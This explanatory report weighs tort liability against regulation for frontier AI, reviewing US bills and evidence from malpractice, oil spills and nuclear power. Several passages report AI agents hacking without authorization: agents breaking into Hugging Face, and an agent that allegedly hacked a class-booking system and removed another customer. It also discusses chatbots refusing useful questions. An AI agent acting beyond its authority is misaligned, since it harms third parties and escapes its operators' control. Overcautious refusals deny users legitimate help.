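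Which effect is stronger probably depends on the developer. A developer with large assets and a good reputation would have more to fear from being identified, and might stop publishing weights. Users could then turn to open models from abroad, and American courts might struggle to collect from foreign developers with few assets in the United States.

Negligence looks like the better rule for open models, because it would let a jury consider whether the developer had tested the model before publishing it and whether attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. Weil accepts that liability cannot deal with all the effects of open release. For example, if one company's published model helps rivals catch up, and a leading developer then rushes out something dangerous, nobody could fairly sue the first company. He suggests that some direct regulation of open models may be warranted.

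### Gap-filler or centerpiece

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. They see tort law as a stopgap until Congress acts and as a useful addition afterwards. Courts can judge each case on its facts when rules have fallen behind the technology, and an industry would find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than a single agency.

They doubt that tort law can be the main instrument, partly because the possible harms are so large. Lawsuits can also take years, and because most cases settle, judges get few chances to clarify the law. Tort law does little about diffuse harms such as election interference. It also has the least effect on the companies that most underestimate the danger, and those companies may release the riskiest models.

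Weil answers that a legislature could settle the liability rules before the first disaster, because the expectation of paying for harm is what changes a company's behavior. Required insurance would restrain overconfident companies. He adds that regulation would slow innovation at least as much as liability for the same gain in safety. Developers who expected to pay for harm would adopt the worthwhile precautions anyway, while regulators would inevitably make some rules too strict and others too lax.

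These are reasonable answers, but they give up much of tort law's practical advantage, which is that it already exists. Weil's plan needs a legislature to impose strict liability, rewrite the law of punitive damages and require insurance, and it needs officials who can estimate the worst harm each model might cause. A government that could do all this could probably also write and enforce some safety rules.

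Van der Merwe and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of nuclear plants and requires them to carry insurance, to show how legislators can reshape tort law. Weil thinks a cap on liability would be a mistake for AI because it would leave the public to bear the largest risks and weaken developers' reasons to reduce them. Regulators can require nuclear plants to be safe because engineers know how to make them safe, but nobody knows how to make a very capable model safe.

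Ramakrishnan has since moved further toward regulation. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared and detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were emerging, and he now considers it urgent to regulate before harm occurs. He especially worries that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers that only they are well placed to find.

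### The argument for using both

The case for combining regulation and liability can be set out in steps. Those marked "contested" are in real dispute.

1. Frontier developers impose risks on people who have not agreed to them.
2. Unless the law intervenes, developers will take more risk than is good for society, because they keep much of the profit and bear little of the harm.
3. Officials cannot write a rule for every serious danger, because developers know more about their models and some dangers are not yet understood. (Contested in degree. Ramakrishnan thinks independent experts with legal access could close much of the gap.)
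4. The prospect of paying for harm makes developers take useful precautions that no rule requires. (Contested. It may also lead them to withhold useful services or avoid looking for dangers, and the evidence from other industries is mixed.)
5. Liability cannot give developers enough reason to prevent harms too large for them to pay for. (Contested. Weil thinks insurance and punitive damages can largely solve this if warning cases are common enough.)
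6. Regulators can reduce the risk of those harms before they happen. (Contested. The regulator must recognize the danger in time and be willing to act.)
7. Lawmakers can write the two sets of rules so that neither badly weakens the other. (Contested. A regulator's approval could, for example, become a shield against lawsuits.)
8. The law should therefore use both.

Step 5 matters most to the dispute over which instrument should come first. If Weil is right about warning cases, and courts would allow the awards he proposes, liability could be the main instrument. But the Supreme Court would probably reject a ratio of 1,000, and the largest insurance policies cover about 1,000 deaths. Regulation has to be the main instrument for the worst catastrophes, even if liability works better for smaller harms that developers can afford to pay for.

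## Bills that would change who pays for AI harm

Judges may need years of lawsuits to decide when a developer must pay for harm its model causes, and judges in different states may disagree. A legislature could settle the matter in one statute. Most of the bills that attempt this would make developers easier to sue, while two would shield them from some suits. None has become law.

The table compares the main proposals that would add liability. A deployer, which some bills call an operator, is a person or company that puts an AI system to use.

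| Proposal | Who could sue | Who would pay | Harm covered | Standard | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act draft (Trahan) | Third parties | Developers | Harm done by AI agents | Strict: reasonable care is no defense | The act must be one that would be unlawful for a person |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley–Murphy) | Attorneys general, and probably hacking victims | Developers and operators | Hacking damage | Developers: no reasonable safeguards. Operators: knowingly running a reckless agent | Hacking only |
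| AI LEAD Act (Durbin–Hawley) | Individuals and attorneys general | Developers, sometimes deployers | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Carelessness, a broken warranty or a dangerous defect | Mostly systems that a developer has sold or distributed |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft (Blackburn) | Injured claimants | Developers, sometimes deployers | Nearly the same as the AI LEAD Act | Nearly the same as the AI LEAD Act | Deployers pay mainly if they modify or misuse a system |
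| Model state bill on strict liability | Victims of a catastrophe | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm | Strict | Smaller harms stay under ordinary law |
| Model state bill on product liability | Injured people | Frontier developers and others in the supply chain | Harm from defective frontier models | A defect | Developers are not the manufacturers of models that others have substantially altered |

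### When an agent does what would be illegal for a person

Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. The name stands for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, according to Targeted News Service. The draft concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, such as logging into accounts, running code and sending messages. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

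The draft addresses a gap in the law on hacking. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without permission and lets a victim who has lost at least $5,000 sue (Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026). When an agent breaks into a computer because that is the quickest way to finish its task, its developer and user may not know about it, in which case neither has the intent the statute requires. Stanciuc relays Weil's warning that nobody would be liable today if an agent did something for which a person could be prosecuted. The warning is slightly overstated because the victim could still sue a careless developer for negligence, but it is accurate if everybody was careful.

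Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Under a US law like Trahan's, the developer would have to pay for the harm if a person who did the same thing would have broken the law. The studio would not have to show what a more careful developer would have done.

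Employers already face a similar rule. If a delivery driver runs a red light at work and hits someone, the employer pays, even if it hired and trained the driver well.

Trahan's approach also avoids part of Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability, which is that developers would make their chatbots refuse useful questions. A pharmacist who correctly states the maximum dose of a painkiller breaks no law, so a developer would gain nothing by making its chatbot refuse the same question. But if "unlawful" includes carelessness as well as crimes and intentional wrongs, a developer could owe damages for any mistaken medical advice, and would again have a reason to make its chatbot refuse.

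Intent is a harder problem. Fraud requires a knowing falsehood, and helping a terrorist is usually a crime only if the helper knows about the plan. Courts cannot apply such laws to an AI agent unless the statute defines knowledge for software. The statute could require judges to infer intent from what the agent did, much as they do with people. Without such a rule, developers would contest intent in almost every case that requires proof of it.

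Ramakrishnan's proposed duty of care for AI agents that act like criminals would keep the negligence standard, so a developer could still argue to a jury that it had been careful. Trahan's draft would make the developer pay even if it had been careful. The difference matters most when a model fails in a way nobody could have predicted.

Rhode Island legislators considered a similar idea in 2025. Their bill, S 358, would have made developers strictly liable to people harmed by a model they were not using, if a human would have been liable for doing the same thing. The legislature did not pass it. Protecting only non-users is a sensible place to start, because they have not agreed to the developer's terms of use and get no benefit from the model in return for the risk.

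### The Senate push over AI hacking

On September 30, a week before Trahan released the draft, Sen. Josh Hawley chaired a subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and other companies had since disclosed similar incidents. Grande (2026), in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, describes the hearing as a bipartisan push to make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

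Support was weaker than that suggests. Hawley's fellow Republicans mostly stressed competition with China, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Sens. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa warned against falling behind. The senators did not agree on next steps, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

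One witness, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm, thought existing tort law was flexible enough to apply to AI agents but urged Congress to adopt strict liability. He also warned that criminal laws written for people may fail because prosecutors have to prove intent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to attend. A spokesperson said OpenAI would work with Hawley on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar."

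Hawley and Sen. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that the bill has separate standards for the two kinds of defendant:

- An operator would be liable under the hacking statute if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
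- A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Liability could be civil or criminal. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop the conduct.

Hawley explained the plan with the principle "if you break it, you pay for it," according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The bill is narrower than that, because a developer that had reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, however much damage its agent did. Nearly every frontier developer has reason to know that its models can hack, because it tests them for that ability. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which a jury would also have to decide in a negligence suit.

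The standard for operators is also hard to apply, because recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious danger, and courts have never had to decide whether software can do that. Judges would probably ask instead whether the operator was reckless. A small business that gave an agent its passwords and left it unsupervised for a weekend could then face a hard question about what it should have expected.

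Supporters of criminal penalties want executives to have a personal stake in preventing harm. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly or face prison. The threat of prison has an advantage over damages because it works even if the company could never pay for the harm. But imprisoning someone for what they "had reason to know" comes close to punishing carelessness, and criminal law usually requires more than that for a serious offense. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that legal experts at an October 13 panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. Congress could meet this objection by requiring actual knowledge for a criminal conviction and keeping the looser standard for civil suits.

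### A federal law of product liability

Hawley and Sen. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the second-ranking Senate Democrat, had introduced a much broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, on September 29, 2025. It would treat every AI system as a product and create a federal right to sue over the harm it causes. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a plaintiff could win against a developer in four ways:

1. by showing that the developer was careless in designing the system, which normally means proving that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk;
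2. by showing that the developer carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about a risk it knew of or should have foreseen;
3. by showing that the system did not do what the developer had expressly promised;
4. by showing that the system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when the developer sold or distributed it.

The fourth ground is strict liability, so the developer would pay even if it had "exercised all possible care." But the bill doesn't define a defective condition. Plaintiffs must prove an alternative design only under the first ground, so they would use the fourth whenever they could not describe a safer model. Developers would answer that a design is not defective unless a better one was possible. The bill's effect would depend on which reading the courts adopted.

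Several provisions would help plaintiffs with problems they face under existing law. A jury could infer a defect from the accident alone if defects usually cause that kind of accident. Plaintiffs would not need to propose an alternative to a "manifestly unreasonable" design. They would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For children, that period would not begin until they turned 18. A system that broke a safety law would count as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses, but complying with every safety law would not rule out a defect.

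The bill would also cover financial losses, which negligence law often does not. If a faulty AI system shut down a port, a self-employed trucker who lost a week's income would have a claim, but a trucking company might not. The bill's part on harm refers to businesses, while its section on who may sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. Congress may not have meant to exclude companies, though a court could easily read the list that way.

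This problem would matter in the attack on Hugging Face, the case that has done most to renew interest in liability. Hugging Face is a company, and OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally. The AI LEAD Act measures a design defect at the time of "sale or distribution," so it applies poorly to a model that its developer never released. Trahan's draft and the Hawley–Murphy bill suit the attack better because they concern what an agent does, regardless of how it reached the market.

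The bill's definition of an AI system is also very broad. It includes software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to make or facilitate recommendations or decisions, which could cover a navigation app or a spreadsheet that calculates loan payments. The bill, though aimed at chatbots and AI agents, would therefore change the law for much of the software industry. A narrower definition would avoid this problem without weakening protection against harm from frontier models.

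#### Which company pays

Several companies may contribute to one injury, such as when a clinic books treatments using an agent that a startup built with a frontier developer's model. The AI LEAD Act would place most of the liability on the developer. A deployer would be liable in its own right only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could normally get the case against it dismissed if the developer was in court and able to pay.

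If the developer could not pay or was outside the court's reach, however, the deployer could be liable for everything the developer would have owed. This gives victims another source of money when a catastrophe bankrupts the developer, but the deployer may be a clinic that had no way to test the model. The bill also counts people who use a system for personal purposes as deployers. Read literally, it could make a person liable for what the bankrupt company that built their agent would have owed. The deployer could demand repayment from the developer, but would recover little from a company with no money. The bill makes foreign developers easier to sue by requiring them to name someone in the United States who can receive a lawsuit.

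Joint and several liability normally means that a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the parties at fault. If a court awards a patient $10 million and finds the developer 30% responsible and a bankrupt startup 70% responsible, the developer pays all $10 million. The AI LEAD Act uses the same phrase but applies it to "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct," which suggests that the developer would pay only $3 million. The sponsors would need to say which result they want.

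The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to escape liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, including terms that restrict where or how a victim can sue. Many clauses that require private arbitration would therefore probably be unenforceable.

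#### Arguments over the bill

The sponsors argue that companies will design for safety if they have to pay for unsafe designs. Tech Justice Law, which represents families suing over chatbots, endorsed the bill when it was introduced and stressed that product liability makes companies consider safety throughout development as well as after something goes wrong (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025). The bill draws partly on a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative state legislators, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

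The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after its passage even if the harm came earlier, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. This is a fair objection to the bill, because a developer cannot go back and make a 2024 model safer, so the retroactive part gives it no useful incentive. That part would help families who have already lost someone, but Congress could drop it with little reduction in the bill's effect on safety.

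According to Mondaq, calling AI systems products would also close off arguments for immunity under Section 230. That is less certain, because the bill's liability provisions do not mention Section 230, and Congress would need to add an explicit exception to settle the question. Congress would also declare in the bill's findings that the bill does not implicate expressive speech, but a court would decide for itself whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers.

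The bill would set minimum protections and let states adopt stronger ones. Companies seeking one national rule would therefore get only part of what they want.

### Blackburn's version, inside a much larger bill

Sen. Marsha Blackburn put very similar liability rules into the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft she released on March 18, 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty over the same wide range of harms. As in the AI LEAD Act, deployers who substantially modified or intentionally misused a system would be liable as if they had developed it, and unfair contract waivers would have no effect.

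Blackburn added a duty of care for chatbots, which the FTC would enforce by treating violations as unfair or deceptive practices. Her draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. The repeal would remove a defense that the AI LEAD Act leaves open, but every website that publishes users' posts would lose it, and most of those sites have nothing to do with frontier AI.

Blackburn (2026) argues in *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Aims to Establish National Safety Standards* that technology companies should have to prevent foreseeable harm, just as the makers of planes, coffee pots and medicines must. Supporters of the draft bill include the Recording Industry Association of America and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Some of them want other parts of the bill, such as the right to sue companies that train AI on copyrighted work without consent. Combining so many subjects attracts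 allies but also gives more industries a reason to oppose the liability rules.

On liability, Blackburn's draft is hard to reconcile with the White House's March framework, although she says it would achieve the framework's aims. The framework asks Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, while the draft would let victims sue developers under federal law and let states adopt stronger protections.

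### Two model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of powerful AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. One would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that the law has always treated this kind of risk as abnormally dangerous, and that the public cannot trust the most powerful companies to take reasonable care.

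The first claim is too confident, since courts have not yet treated AI this way. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they regard AI as socially useful. Supporters therefore have a reason to go to legislatures, which do not have to follow the courts' tests. Calo also thinks negligence law can push developers toward better testing, as it has in computer security. But the comparison with computer security is less reassuring for harms far larger than any company could pay for.

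If strict liability applied only to catastrophes, the ordinary rules would still cover everyday answers about health or computer code, where Ramakrishnan's objection is most convincing. But catastrophes are the harms a developer is least able to pay for, so the judgment-proof problem would remain. The bill would change developers' behavior more if a state also required insurance.

The second model bill would declare frontier models to be products and their developers manufacturers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) lists factors for deciding whether a model is defective, including its control mechanisms, its safety and security protocols, and the testing it received before release. Plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect, but they would no longer first have to argue that product liability law applies to software. This modest change would have a large practical benefit, because courts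 disagree on that question and developers exploit the uncertainty.

The bill would also authorize joint and several liability along the supply chain. The Future of Life Institute says developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model should share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

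A developer would not count as the manufacturer of a model that a third party had substantially altered. For open models, the developer's liability would depend almost entirely on what "substantially" means. If the word covered a few hours of extra training to remove a model's safeguards, a developer could publish a dangerous model and owe nothing for the most predictable kind of misuse. Under a narrower reading, the developer might have to pay for attacks by people it had never dealt with. A legislature could reduce the problem by excusing the developer only when the alteration was not reasonably foreseeable.

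### Bills that would protect developers

Sen. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from suits over errors that arise when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses their product at work. According to PYMNTS, a developer would have to publish the model's key design specifications and a model card, which describes what the model can do and where it fails, to qualify. The protection would override state law, but the bill text on Congress.wiki preserves claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and harm outside professional use. The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* (2025) reports that the bill excludes self-driving vehicles and developers who act recklessly.

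The case for this bill is that a professional knows the client, has a duty to check the work and often carries insurance, while the developer cannot see how the professional uses the tool. For example, a doctor who reads that a model is unreliable on children's scans can decide not to use it on those scans.

Suppose an AI tool misses a tumor because its developer carelessly left a common type of scan out of its tests. If the doctor had no reason to distrust the tool, the patient has no malpractice claim, and Lummis's bill would also rule out a claim against the developer, so the patient would recover nothing. Disclosure helps only with faults that the developer has found and published. Lummis could fix this by protecting developers only from claims over faults they disclosed.

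The RISE Act would have little effect on catastrophic risk, because it applies only when a professional uses AI to serve a client, which excludes harm caused by a terrorist or an escaped AI agent. Illinois's SB 3444 would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophes that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified only if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

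Because negligence law already protects careful companies, such a shield would mainly benefit developers that were careless but not reckless, such as one that skipped a test its rivals all ran. This weakens the best argument for the shield, which is that one unforeseeable misuse could otherwise destroy a company that had followed its published safety plan. Under the shield, the same carelessness could also make a developer liable for 99 deaths but not for 100. Illinois instead passed SB 315, which preserves injured people's existing claims.

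### Prospects in the next Congress

The White House has praised liability but has not proposed expanding it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build," and David Sacks argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules. The new Super Intelligence Force has warned AI companies to report incidents promptly and repair any harm. These statements are hard to reconcile with the March framework. They also assume that existing law makes the creators liable, which it often may not when an agent breaks into a computer without anyone's knowledge.

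The federal bills described here that have been introduced will lapse on January 3, 2027. The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will need new lead sponsors, because Durbin and Lummis did not seek re-election. Democrats will control both chambers, but their proposals differ on whether developers who were careful should still pay for harm. Trahan would make them pay, while Cantwell's outline calls for accountability for "foreseeable" harms, which sounds more like negligence.

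Any bill will need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Hawley's vote is probably the easiest to win. His bill with Murphy would excuse a developer that had reasonable safeguards, so Democrats who want strict liability may have to accept a weaker standard or limit strict liability to a few kinds of harm. Break-ins by AI agents are the most likely place to start, since both parties have drafted bills that would cover them.

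## Whether the threat of lawsuits would make developers safer

A developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to make its models safer, but that reason may be too weak to change what it does. AI developers have faced too few lawsuits for anyone to measure how they respond. But economists have worked out when the threat should be strong enough, and changes in the liability rules for doctors, tanker owners and nuclear operators provide some evidence from other fields.

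### Four conditions for choosing liability or regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four conditions that decide whether lawsuits or safety rules control a danger better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company that causes the harm can pay for it, whether that company might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

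Developers usually know more about frontier AI than officials do, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. Weil told AXRP that most of the expertise is inside the leading developers and that the government would struggle to hire enough of it. Liability also lets each developer choose precautions that suit its own model, while officials have to write one rule for several companies. But officials sometimes know things that developers don't, such as which terrorist groups are looking for help with a pathogen. And if every developer underestimates a danger, the prospect of damages won't make any of them careful enough.

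A developer's ability to pay matters more as the harm grows. The largest developers could pay for a $2 billion accident, but a pandemic would cost more than any company owns. At that scale, the judgment-proof problem becomes an argument for regulation.

A developer is unlikely to escape a lawsuit when a family can read the chatbot's conversations, but much more likely to when hackers leave no record of the model they used. *Acting with AI* (2026) adds that courts will have trouble dividing fault between developers and users, because a developer cannot predict which mistake a model will make in response to a new request, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take to finish a vague task. According to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*, even patients, who normally know who treated them, seldom make claims for real injuries, and only a small fraction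 of those injuries lead to payment.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts and lawyers cost money only after somebody is harmed. A regulator costs money every year, even when it inspects companies that would never have hurt anyone. This difference matters little for frontier AI because so few companies train the models. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point.

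These conditions support liability for harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice, where the patient's family can identify a developer able to pay, and regulation for harms such as a pandemic or an untraceable cyberattack.

### What a precaution is worth to a developer

Shavell put the argument into a formula in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company that must pay for the harm it causes will choose the level of care that makes this total as small as possible:

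x + p × q × min(h, y)

- x is what the company spends on care.
- p is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises.
- q is the chance that the victims sue.
- h is the harm and y is what the company owns, and it pays whichever is smaller.

The best result for society comes from minimizing the sum of what a company spends on precautions and the harm it is expected to cause, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. But a company facing lawsuits weighs its spending only against the damages it expects to pay, so it takes too little care whenever its victims might not sue or the harm might exceed its assets.

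In a hypothetical case, a developer can spend $50 million on a precaution, such as another month of testing, that cuts the chance of a $2 billion harm from 5% to 1%. The precaution prevents $80 million of harm on average, so society gains if the developer buys it. The developer's decision depends on comparing the $50 million with what the developer itself would save.

| Rule | What the precaution saves the developer | Does the developer buy it? |
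|---|---|---|
| A $1 million fine, owed only if the harm occurs | 4% × $1 million = $40,000 | No |
| Negligence, with a 30% chance that the victims win | 5% × 30% × $2 billion = $30 million | No |
| Strict liability, with a 90% chance that the victims recover | 4% × 90% × $2 billion = $72 million | Yes |

The calculation for negligence uses the full 5% because a developer that takes the precaution has been careful and owes nothing, even if the accident happens anyway. Under strict liability, the developer would still pay for the remaining 1%.

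The fine looks ineffective partly because the example assumes that officials act only after a disaster. A fine for skipping the precaution itself could work much better. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum rate, a 100-day violation would cost the developer $100 million. The developer would buy the precaution if a rule clearly required it and the developer thought officials were more likely than not to catch the violation.

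The results for liability also depend on the assumptions. The next table varies these one at a time, and the developer buys the precaution only where the saving is above $50 million.

| Changed assumption | Saving under negligence | Saving under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $72 million |
| Victims have a 70% chance of recovering under either rule | $70 million | $56 million |
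| The developer can pay no more than $500 million | $7.5 million | $18 million |
| The developer thinks the danger is a fifth of its true size | $6 million | $14.4 million |
| The developer pays five years later, discounts future costs by 10% a year and owes no interest | About $19 million | About $45 million |

Strict liability is the stronger incentive in the original example only because victims recover three times as often under it. If victims were equally likely to win under either rule, negligence would give the developer more reason to buy the precaution, because a careful developer would owe nothing. Negligence is enough to make the developer buy it once victims have a 50% chance of winning, while strict liability requires 62.5%. The argument for strict liability depends on how much easier it makes a victim's case. It removes the dispute over what a careful developer would have done,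 but the victim must still show which model caused the harm. If investigators could trace only one attack in five, the precaution would save the developer at most $16 million under strict liability, so the developer would skip it.

Negligence law also works only if courts can tell whether a developer was careful. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* argues that courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages companies from entering a market or trying something new. A developer that expects a jury to blame it whatever it does has less reason to pay for precautions, and may decide not to release its model.

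The example leaves out customers, who may abandon a company whose product hurts people. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces already encourage companies to prevent small accidents and injuries caused by their products, but give them too little reason to prevent catastrophes that strike outsiders. A developer might fix a chatbot that endangers its users even if nobody could sue, but it has less commercial reason to stop a subscriber from using the chatbot in a terrorist attack on strangers.

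Shavell's model can also support using regulation and liability together. A regulator that cannot tell which companies are riskier must set one standard for all of them, which is too lax for the riskiest. The threat of damages can lead those companies to take more care than the standard requires. But if victims seldom sue, or companies own too little to pay the damages, liability does not make any company safer than the standard already does.

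### Doctors and malpractice law

The best evidence on whether lawsuits make people careful comes from medicine, because American states changed their malpractice laws at different times. Researchers can compare how care changed after one state's reform with how it changed over the same years in states that kept their existing laws.

Many states have capped malpractice damages for losses such as pain and suffering. If fear of large awards made doctors careful, care should have become worse after a cap. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) tests this with hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008.

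The quality of medical care hardly changed under the caps on damages. In the simplest comparison, death rates for selected conditions such as heart attacks and strokes rose by 0.8%, and preventable complications in childbirth fell by 1.2%, but neither change was statistically significant. The data could not rule out some harm, but even at the upper end of the 95% ranges, the caps would have made five measures of hospital and outpatient care worse by only 4% to 7%. Cancer screening rates also barely changed.

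Some states saw much larger effects from a different reform, which held doctors to a national standard of care instead of the customs of their own area. Frakes and Jena estimated that, where care had been worse than the national average, the change cut deaths from the selected conditions by 9% and preventable childbirth complications by 42%, after allowing for other differences between states. Care did not get worse where it had been above average.

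Frakes and Jena explain the contrast by noting that courts in malpractice cases mostly judge doctors by customary practice. Larger awards then increase the penalty for falling below a standard that doctors set themselves, but do little to raise that standard. If courts judge AI developers by what other developers do, larger awards could have as little effect. A clear and demanding standard might have a much larger effect. Courts have more freedom in AI cases than they usually have with doctors, because they can find a whole industry careless, but they have not yet said what a careful frontier developer must do.

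Other researchers have found more deterrence. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) linked malpractice caps to higher rates of preventable harm in hospitals. An earlier version compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, and found that patient safety generally fell, according to Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law*. The published paper found the increase in certain non-fatal injuries, according to a summary from Zabinski's employer. According to Jotwell, where law professors review new scholarship, the measures come from billing records, which miss some injuries, and Zabinski and Black accept that some other change in health care could explain the result.

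*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) found that most studies showed no association between doctors' liability risk and the quality of care. The review covered 37 studies, according to a federal health agency's summary. Of the 12 that used measures such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, seven found no association and five found an association in some analyses. An editorial in the same journal, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that combining subtle legal reforms with other measures of risk, such as insurance premiums, may have hidden a real effect.

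The editorial also observed that doctors often misunderstand the law and do not respond to real differences in their exposure to lawsuits. Lawsuits may affect frontier AI developers more. Developers have large legal departments, so they should respond more closely to the law, and they would have to pay much of a large award themselves, whereas insurance pays most malpractice awards. But a developer may not know which precaution would prevent a new kind of failure, while patient injuries are familiar and have known remedies.

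Liability can also make people less safe. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) points out that lower liability costs can make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them. Similarly, a developer that withdrew a useful diagnostic model for fear of lawsuits might leave patients worse off, and a count of injuries caused by AI would not include them.

### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

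In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which greatly increased what shipowners had to pay. The act made owners liable for cleanup and damages up to $1,200 per gross ton, or $120 million for a tanker of 100,000 gross tons (Jin 1999). The limit did not apply if an owner had been grossly negligent or had broken a safety regulation, and states could impose unlimited liability.

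Spills then declined. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) reported less oil spilled than in earlier five-year periods, and Coast Guard statistics showed no spill of more than a million gallons in the decade after 1990. Letourneau's *The Legacy of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (2024) says that spills in US waters have fallen in both number and volume since the act, and gives it much of the credit.

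The liability rules in particular are much harder to credit. The same act required tankers to have double hulls and phased out single-hulled ships according to their size and age, as the National Academies describe. A second hull can keep oil in the ship after a collision whether or not the owner fears a lawsuit. A few huge spills also account for most of the oil in the statistics, so the total can be low for a decade by chance. Comparing spills before and after 1990 cannot separate the effect of liability from those of double hulls and chance.

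A year after the act passed, Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* reported that tanker owners were also trying to shield themselves from unlimited liability, and that industry officials thought some of their methods could increase the risk of spills. Those officials had a reason to criticize the law, but it did give owners an incentive to avoid liability. An AI company could similarly limit its liability by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary that owned almost nothing.

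According to Letourneau, the insurance market adapted, and the mutual insurers that cover most shipowners came to offer up to $1 billion in coverage for a major spill. That is encouraging for people who want AI developers to carry insurance, although the shipowners' insurers had decades of spills to study when setting prices.

### Nuclear power under a cap on liability

Congress took nearly the opposite approach to nuclear power when it capped operators' liability in the Price-Anderson Act. In Shavell's formula, the cap is like a reduction in y, the most a company can lose, so operators should have become less careful unless something else restrained them.

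Weil, who opposes such a cap for AI, accepts that nuclear power has been much safer than coal or gas, and about as safe as wind and solar. The act removed the threat of unlimited damages, so that threat cannot explain the safety record. Strict safety regulation is a more likely cause. Weil thinks this regulation, which became tougher after 1974, also stifled almost all growth in nuclear power.

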